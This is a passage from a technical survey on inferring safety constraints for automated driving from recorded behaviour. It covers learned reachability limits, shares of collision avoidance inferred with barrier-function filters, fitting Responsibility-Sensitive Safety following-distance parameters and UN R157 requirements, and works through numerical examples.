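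The learned region therefore depends on the vehicle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so at that speed its driver never gets closer than 25 metres to a wall. A lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres. Under the car's learned constraint, the lorry would be classed as safe at 30 metres, when it could no longer stop in time. Fixing the ellipse keeps the obstacle separate from the behaviour, but the learned rate of approach still reflects the cars and drivers in the recordings.

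### A guarantee against reasonable drivers

A positive value in the learned check means that the ego car can avoid a collision for two seconds if the other driver stays within the learned limit. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance no longer holds if that driver exceeds the limit.

They argue that this is acceptable because every usable check makes some assumption about other drivers. A car that guarded against all physically possible manoeuvres could hardly drive next to anyone, and a driver approaching from behind will seldom accelerate into the car in front. They also suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behaviour, so that the learned check doesn't have to cover rare events alone. According to *Safety with Agency*, the conditions under which a robot must be safe are a social contract between its operator, the public and policymakers. On that view, choosing which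 manoeuvres to guard against is partly political, and recordings of what drivers usually do are one reasonable place to start.

The argument for the worst-case check is that collisions often involve drivers who are not behaving reasonably. A drunk or distracted driver may be outside the learned limit just when the check is needed. The method learns from collision-free recordings, in which such behaviour is rare, and the loss can discard it even when it appears. The worst-case check covers that driver too, as long as the model of the car is right, and its caution had very little downside on the NGSIM recordings.

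Veer and Pavone, two of the 2022 paper's researchers, later worked on the missing data with Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) points out that incident-free recordings give little guidance near the edge of what is safe, so the team used US government crash reports. They asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to judge 1,275 possible driving actions as unsafe, safe or reasonable, where "reasonable" meant safe and something a sensible driver would probably choose.

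| Similar cases shown to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crashes | 53% | 50% |

The crash reports made the model much better at recognising reasonable actions, but it missed half of the unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues think the model sometimes treated the absence of a similar crash as a sign of safety, since their collection had only about 1,400 reports. A learned limit on behaviour can fail in a similar way, by ruling out actions that drivers might take but that do not appear in the recorded data.

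Limits can also come from traffic law. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, predicts every position another car could reach while obeying assumed traffic rules. As with learned limits, its guarantee holds only if other drivers stay within the limits. Anyone can read the rules, but they don't describe how people actually drive.

A planner can also learn the limits of each driver it meets. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the planner keeps an ellipse containing all the accelerations it has observed from a particular driver, and enlarges it whenever a new acceleration falls outside. If a driver has never accelerated or braked at more than 1 metre per second squared, the planner predicts that the car will be within 2 metres of its constant-speed position two seconds later. If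 the driver instead brakes at 6 metres per second squared for those two seconds, the car will be 12 metres behind that position.

Yang and colleagues' safety theorems therefore require that no such surprise occurs during the planning period. An engineer can avoid this weakness by including the worst-case accelerations from the start, but the ellipse never shrinks, so the planner would then learn nothing from observing the driver. It would still have one advantage over a plain worst-case check, because it prepares two plans with the same first steps, one for the expected traffic and one that avoids everywhere the other car could go. The car can therefore drive normally as long as the second plan remains available.

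## Who gives way: inferring how agents share a collision-avoidance constraint

Leung and colleagues made the ego car solely responsible for satisfying the learned limit, but on a road both drivers usually give way a little. A shared constraint doesn't say how they divide the effort. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are on a line at positions 0 and 2, in metres, and choose their velocities directly. Agent 1 wants a velocity of 1 and agent 2 wants −1, so they would approach each other at 2 metres per second. The barrier function is b = (x₁ − x₂)² − 1, which keeps them at least 1 metre apart. With α(b) = b, the barrier condition is

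−4(u₁ − u₂) ≥ −3, or u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0.75.

The agents therefore have to reduce their closing speed by 1.25 metres per second. Agent 1 could make the whole reduction, giving velocities of −0.25 and −1, or agent 2 could, giving velocities of 1 and 0.25. A planner that controls only agent 1 has to predict how much of the reduction agent 2 will make. If both agents make the full reduction, they back away from each other, and if each leaves it to the other, they reach the minimum distance in half a second.

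### A weight on each agent's deviation

Remy and colleagues describe the division with a safety filter that chooses both agents' actions together:

minimum of γ₁‖u₁ − a₁‖² + γ₂‖u₂ − a₂‖², subject to the shared barrier condition.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the nominal actions, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each weight determines how strongly the objective penalizes that agent for deviating from its nominal action, so an agent with a low weight yields more.

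In the example, both velocities affect the gap equally, and the solution makes γ₁ times agent 1's deviation equal to γ₂ times agent 2's. If γ₁ is 0.2, agent 1 makes 80 percent of the correction. It slows by 1 metre per second and agent 2 slows by 0.25, so their velocities are 0 and −0.75.

The full version adds two terms. One lets the agents violate the barrier condition slightly, with a large penalty. The other penalizes each agent by β times its squared action, so that the problem still has a unique solution when a weight is zero. This second penalty also slows an agent with a low weight when no other agent is near. With β = 0.1, the value used for the human data, an agent with a weight of 0.2 and a desired velocity of 1 would move at only 0.67, even with no other agent on the line.

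### Fitting the weights

The program infers the weights by following the gradient of the prediction error, as Palafox and colleagues' program did for the two spacecraft. It solves the filter, rather than a game, for every recorded state and compares the filtered actions with the recorded ones. When actions enter the dynamics linearly, the filter is a convex quadratic program, and existing software can differentiate its solution. In the example, the filter predicts velocities of −0.25 + 1.25γ₁ and −1 + 1.25γ₁. At the starting value of γ₁ = 0.5, both predictions are 0.375 above the recorded velocities of 0 and −0.75. Lowering γ₁ to 0.2 reduces both errors to zero.

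One pair of weights for a whole dataset would mean that the same agent always gives way. Remy and colleagues therefore let a neural network calculate the weights from the situation, such as the cars' relative position and speed. Which car the observer calls agent 1 shouldn't matter, so they require symmetry. If r is the state of car 2 relative to car 1, then

γ₁(r) + γ₁(−r) = 1.

The formula γ₁(r) = ½[1 + tanh(φ(r) − φ(−r))], where φ can be any network, ensures that γ₁(r) + γ₁(−r) = 1. A recording of one car overtaking another therefore also provides information about the same situation with the labels swapped. For larger groups, the construction sums φ over every ordering of the other agents, which means 120 orderings for six agents and 362,880 for ten.

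The weights depend only on the situation, so two drivers in the same position get the same weight, and the model can't represent an aggressive driver.

### The share depends on the assumed intention

Suppose the observer records velocities of 0 for agent 1 and −0.75 for agent 2, and knows that agent 2's desired velocity was −1. The inferred weight then depends on the desired velocity the observer assumes for agent 1.

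| Velocity agent 1 wanted | Given up by agent 1 | Given up by agent 2 | Inferred γ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

If agent 1 intended to stand still all along, agent 2 did all the yielding. The filter reproduces the recorded velocities exactly in all three cases, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumed intention is right.

The weights also don't measure how much the agents yielded in total. The best fit would be γ₁ = 0.5 if both had ignored the barrier and continued at 1 and −1, and also if both had given up the full 1.25 and backed away. Only the size of the remaining error distinguishes these encounters from a fair compromise.

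### Synthetic agents and people swapping lanes

The first tests used synthetic data, with two agents on a line and six in a plane. For each group, Remy and colleagues sampled 128 random states and nominal actions, applied the filter with known weights and added noise with a variance of 0.1. From random starting guesses, the estimates quickly converged to the true weights, even when these changed over time. The noise was substantial, with a standard deviation (0.32) larger than agent 2's whole correction in the line example (0.25). But the program was given the true nominal actions, so the tests didn't address the method's main weakness.

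The human data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. No traffic rule determined who should go first. The barrier was an ellipse around the other car, based on the cars' sizes.

The team didn't know what the drivers intended, so they wrote a formula for it. In it, each driver steers towards the other lane, more sharply the longer the change takes. The driver behind wants to hold a steady speed, while the driver in front wants to accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared if the other is catching up. A driver in front who always meant to hold a steady speed therefore appears to have given up that acceleration because of the other car.

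In a single recording, one car started 3 metres behind the other and 2 metres per second faster, overtook it and changed lanes first. The slower driver, who braked to let the other past, did more of the yielding at first. The overtaking driver's share rose after the pass, when the other car was in the way of the lane change.

The team then trained the network on all the recordings in which a faster car came from behind and overtook. The network learned that the slower car gives way, which matches the behaviour, but the team had selected recordings in which the slower car did so. Training on the whole dataset gave a similar result because most of its drivers behaved the same way.

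When the cars started level at the same speed, sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. The network then gave both drivers equal shares in every situation, even after one had pulled ahead. To see why, suppose agent 1 in the line example has a weight of 0.2 in half the recordings and 0.8 in the other half. The recorded velocities are then 0 and −0.75 half the time, and 0.75 and 0 the rest. The single weight that fits best is 0.5, which predicts velocities of 0.375 and −0.375 that appear in none of the recordings.

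### A distribution over shares

In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) address this by learning a probability distribution over the weights. Their network converts a random number and the recent motion into weights, then passes them through the filter. In a synthetic test, two agents approached each other in a corridor, and each was equally likely to do most of the yielding. The network recovered both possibilities.

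They also applied it to five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection, with up to six cars at a time. The observer assumed that every driver wanted to reach 10 metres per second. In the table, the error is the average distance between predicted and actual positions over one second, and a miss is a prediction that is off by more than a metre at some point.

| Prediction method | Average error | Misses |
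|---|---|---|
| Every driver does as intended | 0.406 m | 49.3% |
| Filter, weights positive and adding up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| Filter, weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.8% |
| Network predicts actions without a filter | 0.140 m | 1.3% |

Most cars moved at a nearly constant speed, and the version with positive weights learned to give every car the same share in every situation. It still had a lower average error than the version with informative shares, so accurate predictions aren't evidence that the shares are right. The network without a filter predicted best, but it doesn't produce shares.

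A negative weight rewards an agent for departing from its assumed intention. Some of these weights may compensate for a wrong assumed intention, since a driver waiting at a junction doesn't want to move at 10 metres per second.

In one scene, a blue car was crossing, a red car was waiting for it, and a green car arrived last. The blue car had a high weight throughout. The green car's weight at first had two likely values, one for speeding up and one for slowing down, then shifted towards yielding as the car got closer. These weights agree with the cars' order of arrival, but the true shares are unknown.

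### Why the weights don't guarantee safety

Remy and colleagues propose using their model to analyse crashes, judge whether a robot's behaviour is socially acceptable, and perhaps adapt a robot to the people around it. They don't claim that it keeps anyone safe, because the filter may violate their barrier function, which they haven't shown to be valid.

Using the filter to drive a car would raise another problem, because the filter chooses both agents' actions and the car controls only its own. A planner that uses an inferred weight of 0.8 slows agent 1 from 1 to 0.75 metres per second, which is enough only if agent 2 stops. If agent 2 continues at −1, they approach each other at 1.75 metres per second, more than twice the limit.

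Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, had earlier divided the constraint itself. Each agent gets a share s, and a larger share means a stricter limit. On the line, the limits are

u₁ ≤ 0.375 − s₁/4 and u₂ ≥ −0.375 + s₂/4, with s₁ + s₂ ≥ 0.

With shares of 1.5 and −1.5, agent 1's velocity can be at most 0 and agent 2's must be at least −0.75. Adding the two limits gives back the shared condition, so if each agent obeys its own limit, both are safe without either needing to know what the other intends.

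The observer can also infer the shares without knowing the agents' intentions, but then can't tell whether an agent held back by choice or because of the constraint. Cosner and colleagues favour the largest shares that the recorded actions satisfy. If agent 1 stands still, they infer s₁ = 1.5, even if it never wanted to move. Under the weighted filter, an agent that never wanted to move would not have yielded at all.

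On recordings from Boston, the learned shares were larger for a following car than for the car in front, and large for a car stopped at an intersection while another crossed. The researchers then used the learned limits to restrict a simulated driver that they had set to accelerate too readily. They ran 120 scenarios of 10 seconds each.

| Limit on the test car | Safety violations | Time off the road | Recorded human driving that breaks the limit |
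|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.83% | 1.48% | 44.0% |
| Equal shares | 2.50% | 0.59% | 8.1% |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 9.5% |

The worst-case limit is clearly a poor description of how people drive. It is much less certain that learned shares are better than equal shares. If the safety figures count scenarios, the difference is one violation against three.

Cosner and colleagues also analysed two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another car, which kept accelerating. They judged the accelerating driver ultimately culpable, but acknowledged that this is one of many possible interpretations.

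### Equal shares and assigned shares

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a popular method for groups of moving agents, fixes each agent's share of the avoidance in advance. Each agent works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision and makes half of the change needed to avoid them. For the two agents on the line, an equal split gives velocities of 0.375 and −0.375 metres per second. If every robot runs the same program, this works without data, negotiation or knowledge of anyone's goal. But a person may not follow the rule. If agent 2 ignores it and agent 1 makes only its half of the change, they approach each other at 1.375 metres per second, well above the limit of 0.75.

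Equal shares can also be impractical among robots. If agent 1 can change its velocity by only 0.25, it can't make its half of the correction, although agent 2 could make up the rest. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) chooses the shares that leave the most constrained robot with as much room to manoeuvre as possible. In simulation, this cut runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives larger shares to robots that can manoeuvre more easily. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), the robots hold an auction to decide which of them enforces each constraint.

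An engineer can also assign the shares in a game. In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) set the ratio of the two players' multipliers for a shared constraint to α to 1 − α. On the line, γ₁ = 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.8 for agent 1. In their simulation, a person and a robot carry a 3-metre load. When the person's α is 0.05, the person walks straight to the goal and the robot takes the longer way round.

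These methods choose shares that suit the robots, and those shares may differ from the ones people use. In *CARGO* (2026), a method for training simulated cars to cooperate, replacing the inferred shares with equal ones cut the average speed from 21.97 to 13.90 metres per second.

### Social value orientation

Drivers may also give way because they care what happens to the other person. Psychologists describe this with social value orientation, an angle φ that weighs a person's own reward against someone else's:

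utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward).

At 0° the person is egoistic, at 45° prosocial and at 90° altruistic. A negative angle means they want the other to do worse. Suppose going first saves a driver 2 seconds and delays the other driver by 3. An egoistic driver goes, but anyone with an angle above about 34° waits.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, learned drivers' reward functions from highway recordings. Their program solves a game for different angles and finds the angle whose predicted trajectory best matches the observed one. Compared with a model in which drivers treat one another as moving obstacles, a game between egoistic drivers reduced the squared position error on 92 recorded merges by 5 percent, a game with the best constant angle for each driver by 18 percent, and a game with an angle updated during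 the merge by 25 percent. The angle describes the situation as well as the driver's character. In one merge, a driver who at first refused to make room became more prosocial and dropped back, then turned egoistic again once the other car was in.

The estimate is informative only while the cars affect each other. In a simulation with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was inaccurate before the merge, converged quickly during the merge, and drifted away afterwards.

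Remy and colleagues object that the rewards include more than safety, so the angle doesn't isolate how much a driver does to avoid a collision. They also say that the observer needs to know the other drivers' rewards and that it is unclear how to apply the angle to more than two agents. But their own method needs the drivers' intentions, which are just as hard to observe. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) adds that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own.

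Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use a simpler estimate of the angle that doesn't require the rewards. They take the arctangent of the distance the other car has just moved divided by the distance the driver's own car has moved. They combine this angle with relative distance, speed and acceleration to predict whether a driver will yield. The angle alone is weak evidence of motives, since any two cars travelling at the same speed get 45°, even if neither driver has noticed the other.

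Because each driver has a separate angle, the approach can describe encounters in which the drivers together do too much or too little to avoid a collision. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played 3,456 rounds of a crossing game, with one player controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. In the best rounds, one player went and the other yielded, and their angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both raced ahead and higher when both held back. Remy and colleagues' weights can't show this difference because they always add up to 1. However, the players were pressing keys for points, and the scoring penalized the pedestrian more for a collision, so the 90° figure may not hold at a real crossing.

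## Following distance: fitting the parameters of a formal safety rule to traffic data

When two cars share a lane, the driver behind is by custom responsible for the gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns this custom into a formula. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS also covers cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, but the following-distance rule is the simplest and shows the problem best. The form of its constraint is fixed, so only the values of four parameters remain to be set.

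### Deriving the distance

Suppose the front car, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at b_f until it stops. It covers v_f²/(2b_f) on the way. The rear car, at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it accelerates at a until then, so it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r. The minimum gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

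d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) when the front car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for its response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4. It travels 31 metres before it brakes and 128 metres while braking. The front car travels 56 metres before stopping. The gap must therefore be about 103 metres, or 3.4 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

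If the rear car's assumed braking rises from 4 to 6, its braking distance falls to 85 metres and the required gap to about 60. A gap of 80 metres is then classed as safe, although it is too short when the assumed value is 4. If the car can really brake at only 4, keeping that gap leads to a collision in the worst case.

When the gap becomes too short, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car must not accelerate at more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds in this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_f or reverses. With several cars nearby, the planner computes the maximum acceleration allowed by each one and stays within the lowest. This works because the rule never requires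 the front car to speed up for the car behind, which could force a car in the middle to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### What ordinary following reveals

Most drivers leave much less than 103 metres at this speed. If we assume they still obey the rule, different parameters must explain the short gaps. With the other values fixed, the next table shows how hard the rear car would have to brake for each recorded gap to be safe.

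| Recorded gap at 30 m/s | Required rear braking |
|---|---|
| 103 m | 4 m/s² |
| 60 m | 6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 7.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 9.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 11.3 m/s² |

Ordinary tyres can't achieve the last value even on a dry road. A driver who leaves 20 metres is relying on the front car not to brake hard, and the recording doesn't show whether that driver has judged the risk or never thought about it. The gap also doesn't determine which parameter to change. The 45-metre gap fits rear braking of 7.3 with a response time of 1 second just as well as rear braking of 6 with a response time of 0.64 seconds.

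Drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so estimating the two braking parameters from observed braking gives values that are too low. For the rear car, this error makes the required gap longer, which is a nuisance, but for the front car it makes the gap shorter, which is dangerous.

Suppose no lead car in the recordings brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the observer sets b_f to 3 and leaves rear braking at 4, the required gap falls to 15 metres. The formula gives 9, but its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Here the rear car brakes harder, and the cars come closest while both are still moving. If the lead car then brakes at 8 with the rear car 15 metres behind, the rear car hits it after about 1.9 seconds, at a closing speed of 13 metres per second.

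Collecting more recordings helps only slowly. If lead cars brake that hard once in 10,000 hours on average, a collection of 10,000 hours has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue against validating a self-driving car by counting the miles it has driven. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatal error in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its planning software.

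### Fitting the rule to traffic and near-crashes

*SafeCast* (2025), a method for forecasting the motion of surrounding cars, sets the response time to 0.8 seconds on highways and infers the acceleration and braking limits from the cars' past trajectories, so that these limits can vary with the weather, the vehicle and the driver. This is sensible for forecasting, which aims to predict what a car will probably do. Using the inferred limits as safety limits would repeat the mistake of assuming that a lead car that has only ever braked at 3 m/s² cannot brake harder.

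Near-crashes are more informative because somebody had to brake or swerve hard. In *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) extracted nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians from 8,000 recorded trips in Shanghai. They simulated the crossing conflicts, the most serious and frequent kind, replacing the recorded car with a virtual one that followed RSS. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for parameters that would maximize safety while minimizing unnecessary caution.

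Such a search produces a range of candidates, none of which can be made safer without becoming more cautious, and someone still has to choose among them. Wang and colleagues found that the calibrated rule was safer in these conflicts than both human drivers and automatic emergency braking. But testing only on conflicts gives little idea of how often the rule would interrupt an ordinary trip.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, used 5,923 normal car-following scenarios as well as 223 near-crashes from Shanghai freeways. They changed the formula itself, not only its numbers. They replaced the maximum acceleration during the response time with the following car's acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and added a gap to leave at standstill. For a car at a steady 30 metres per second, the first change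 shortens the required distance from 103 metres to about 86. This assumes that the following car won't start to accelerate just as the front car brakes, which an automated car can ensure but a human driver may not.

The modified rule let cars drive faster and closer together in normal traffic. In most of the near-crashes, it also raised the average minimum time to collision (the time until impact if both cars kept their speeds) from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with another. RSS made at least 80 percent of the near-crashes less severe. These improvements over the human drivers are large, but they also depend on the controllers, which the researchers had to modify because the new formula made the acceleration unstable.

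*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) tries to fit the rule's parameters using few recordings of dangerous driving. It chooses them by optimisation and checks them against both safe and safety-critical driving in Los Angeles. Any such fit has to balance false alarms, where the rule flags harmless driving, against missed conflicts, where it flags nothing before a near-crash. Assuming that the rear vehicle brakes less hard lengthens the required gap, which reduces missed conflicts but adds false alarms.

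That balance is hard to strike because conflicts are rare. A rule that flagged every near-crash in Hassanin and colleagues' data and only 10 percent of the normal scenarios would still raise 592 false alarms and 223 correct ones. The proportion of false alarms would be far higher on the road, where near-crashes are much rarer than in that data.

Researchers can also replace the fixed formula with a learned measure of collision risk. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) learn one from everyday driving without crash labels, then test it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. This avoids guessing a braking limit but gives up the safety proof that depends on it.

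### Monitoring, filtering and testing

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as instructions for driving. Engineers check these conditions at three stages.

A run-time monitor compares the current gap with d_min and triggers the proper response when the gap is too short. Applied literally, this rule makes the car brake abruptly. If the gap is 102 metres instead of 103, the car brakes a second later at 4 metres per second squared, hard enough for passengers to notice. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a version for human-driven cars that follows a chosen braking profile, so the car can intervene mildly. This version retains the RSS guarantee as long as everyone complies.

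The rule can also filter plans before the car acts on them. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) builds an extended form of RSS into a motion planner, and describes earlier work that used the rule as a mask in reinforcement learning to prevent collisions during both training and testing. A planner that looks ahead can slow the car gradually and may never need the emergency response.

Testers use the rule to find and judge dangerous situations. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) applies it to simulated encounters because a crash that follows an improper response reveals a fault in the car, but other crashes may not.

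*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) searches the highD recordings for pairs of cars that start at a safe distance and later come too close. Its safe-distance formula uses a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, in the same units. The researchers chose the rear car's braking so that the distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which is to leave half the speedometer reading in metres. At 108 kilometres per hour, the rule of thumb gives 54 metres and the formula gives 53. They used no traffic data for this fit, which shows how freely the parameters can be adjusted to produce a distance that people already accept.

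### What the standards settle

Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022) covers what developers of an automated car should assume about other road users. For a set of scenarios, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour that any safety model must take into account, such as how hard a lead car may brake. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that a system is safe. It leaves the choice of numbers to a companion document, IEEE 3321, which describes ways to find and validate values for different performance targets.

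IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) records that IEEE 3321 was published in April 2025 and an amendment to IEEE 2846 in May 2026. The amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is more specific. It governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. For speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, it sets minimum time gaps to the vehicle in front that increase with speed, reaching 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60. Above that speed, national rules on following distance apply.

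The regulation also sets requirements for what the car must survive:

- If the lead car brakes as hard as it can, the system must avoid a collision, unless that car has just cut in and taken away the gap. The regulation gives no number for "as hard as it can".
- If a slower car cuts in at a constant speed after at least 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, the system must avoid it whenever the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 metres per second, that is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres.
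- In an ordinary lane change, where no more specific traffic rule applies, the system may not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and must leave a gap of one second.

The last requirement assumes something about how the other driver reacts. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car is approaching at 36. If the system has had a full view of the other car for at least a second before the manoeuvre, it may assume that the driver begins braking 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts. The other car gains 2.4 metres before it brakes and 6 metres while braking, and 30 metres must remain between the cars, so the system needs a gap of 38.4 metres at the start.

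An annex gives guidance on which collisions count as preventable, using two models of a competent and careful driver. The second model uses a formula much like the RSS formula, with no acceleration during the response time. It sets the response time at 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared, maximum braking at 6 and the other car's maximum braking at 7. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the modelled driver starts to brake gently once the gap falls below about 75 metres. Braking reaches 2 metres per second squared at a gap of 55 metres and 4 below about 35 metres. Another measure, based on how fast the cars are closing, can raise it to 6. This gradual response is closer to how people drive than the RSS threshold.

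GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of the regulation's amendments, summarises four supplements up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the following distances or driver models. The United Nations treaty register lists later amendments, up to January 2026.

A broader regulation on automated driving would require automated cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). It can't be adopted before the end of January 2027, because a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months to object. UN News had expected in June that it would take effect in about a month. The regulation may leave more to the manufacturer. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they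 determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and would allow different approaches.

### Setting the numbers by agreement

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters. A driver can't know how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming no limit would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which requires 159 metres in the example and would bring busy traffic to a halt. Choosing any shorter distance means accepting some risk on everyone's behalf. If everyone uses the same value, each driver, and later a court, can know what the others were entitled to assume. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also treats the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that each society can set for itself.

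There is also an objection in principle to fitting these parameters, because a safety rule should state how drivers ought to behave, and recordings only show how they do. If most drivers on a road leave a one-second gap, one second will satisfy a rule fitted to them, whether or not that gap is safe. The limits that Leung and colleagues learned for a reachability game carry the same risk, because they also describe drivers' habits.

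But an agreement can't change how cars brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that road and vehicle conditions vary so much that two cars can follow the RSS rules and still end up in danger. Suppose the rear car keeps the agreed 103 metres but reaches a wet stretch where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, while the car in front is on dry road and brakes at 8. The rear car would need a gap of 145 metres. A regulator could require the longer gap everywhere, but other drivers would move into it, and the automated car would have to brake each time.

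It also matters who agrees on the assumptions. The IEEE working group's eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. Companies know the engineering best, but they also benefit from assumptions that let their cars drive closer to others.

Elli (2021) suggests that researchers calibrate the minimum distance on recorded driving so that regulators can see the level of risk they are choosing. That seems better than relying on recordings or regulators alone, though the parameters need different treatment. A manufacturer can measure its own car's response time and braking on a test track, in both wet and dry conditions. It can't measure the braking of every car its customers will follow, and traffic recordings underestimate that braking, which makes the minimum distance too short. The case for an agreed value is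 therefore strongest for the front car's braking, with crash and near-crash records used to check that the value isn't too low.

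## Why different constraints can explain the same trajectories

Recordings often fit more than one constraint, as with the 45-metre gap between two cars on a motorway. Better recordings resolve some of these ambiguities, but others remain however much data the observer collects, because two constraints can produce exactly the same behaviour. The table lists four sources of ambiguity and what might resolve each.

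| Source | Two explanations of the same motion | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement never matters | A robot needs 1 metre or 1.5, but its partner always keeps 2 | A less demanding partner |
| A preference looks like a rule | A driver had to stop at 5, or wanted to | A different situation or goal |
| Some collisions are unavoidable | The rule covers the obstacle, or also every state from which the vehicle must hit it | Vehicles that brake or turn differently |
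| The recordings are all safe | Nobody went there because it was forbidden, or because nobody needed to | Better-scoring alternatives that nobody took |

### A requirement that never matters

When one agent needs a gap of 1 metre and its partner needs 2, a recording shows only that the first needs at most 2 metres. Zhang and colleagues point out that more recordings of the pair would not help. If the first agent needed 1.5 metres instead of 1, the two agents would have the same equilibria.

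Their theorem generalises this example by splitting the unknown constraint into two parts, g₁ and g₂. Suppose that every trajectory that satisfies the dynamics, the known constraints and g₁ also satisfies g₂ with room to spare. If this is true under both the true parameter θ* and another value θ, and g₁ is the same for both, then

D(θ) = D(θ*),

where D(θ) is the set of all trajectories that satisfy every agent's KKT conditions under θ.

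Any trajectory in D(θ) satisfies g₂ strictly, so by complementary slackness the multipliers for g₂ are zero and g₂ drops out of the stationarity equation. The other conditions are the same under θ and θ*, so the trajectory also satisfies them under θ* with the same multipliers. The argument also works in the other direction.

The recording of the driver who wanted to stop at 4 metres also gave little information about the required gap, but a recording of a driver with a more distant goal would have been enough to determine it. When the theorem applies, no recording is enough. An agent's dynamics can make a rule impossible to identify in the same way. For example, a lorry whose engine can't take it above 90 kilometres per hour drives identically whether the speed limit is 100 or 120.

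The ambiguity depends on the first agent having room to spare. If it also needed exactly 2 metres, it would sometimes be the one to give way, as robot 1 did when it stood at −0.5. A single recording of it giving way would show that its requirement is 2 metres.

Robot 1's hidden distance requirement matters when its partner changes. Suppose robot 1 wants to be at 0, and its new partner wants to be at 0.5 and needs only half a metre of separation. Robot 1 will retreat to −0.5 if it needs 1 metre and to −1 if it needs 1.5, so an observer can infer its requirement from the new pairing. Without such a recording, it is safest to plan for 2 metres, the largest value consistent with the existing recordings.

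### A rule or a preference

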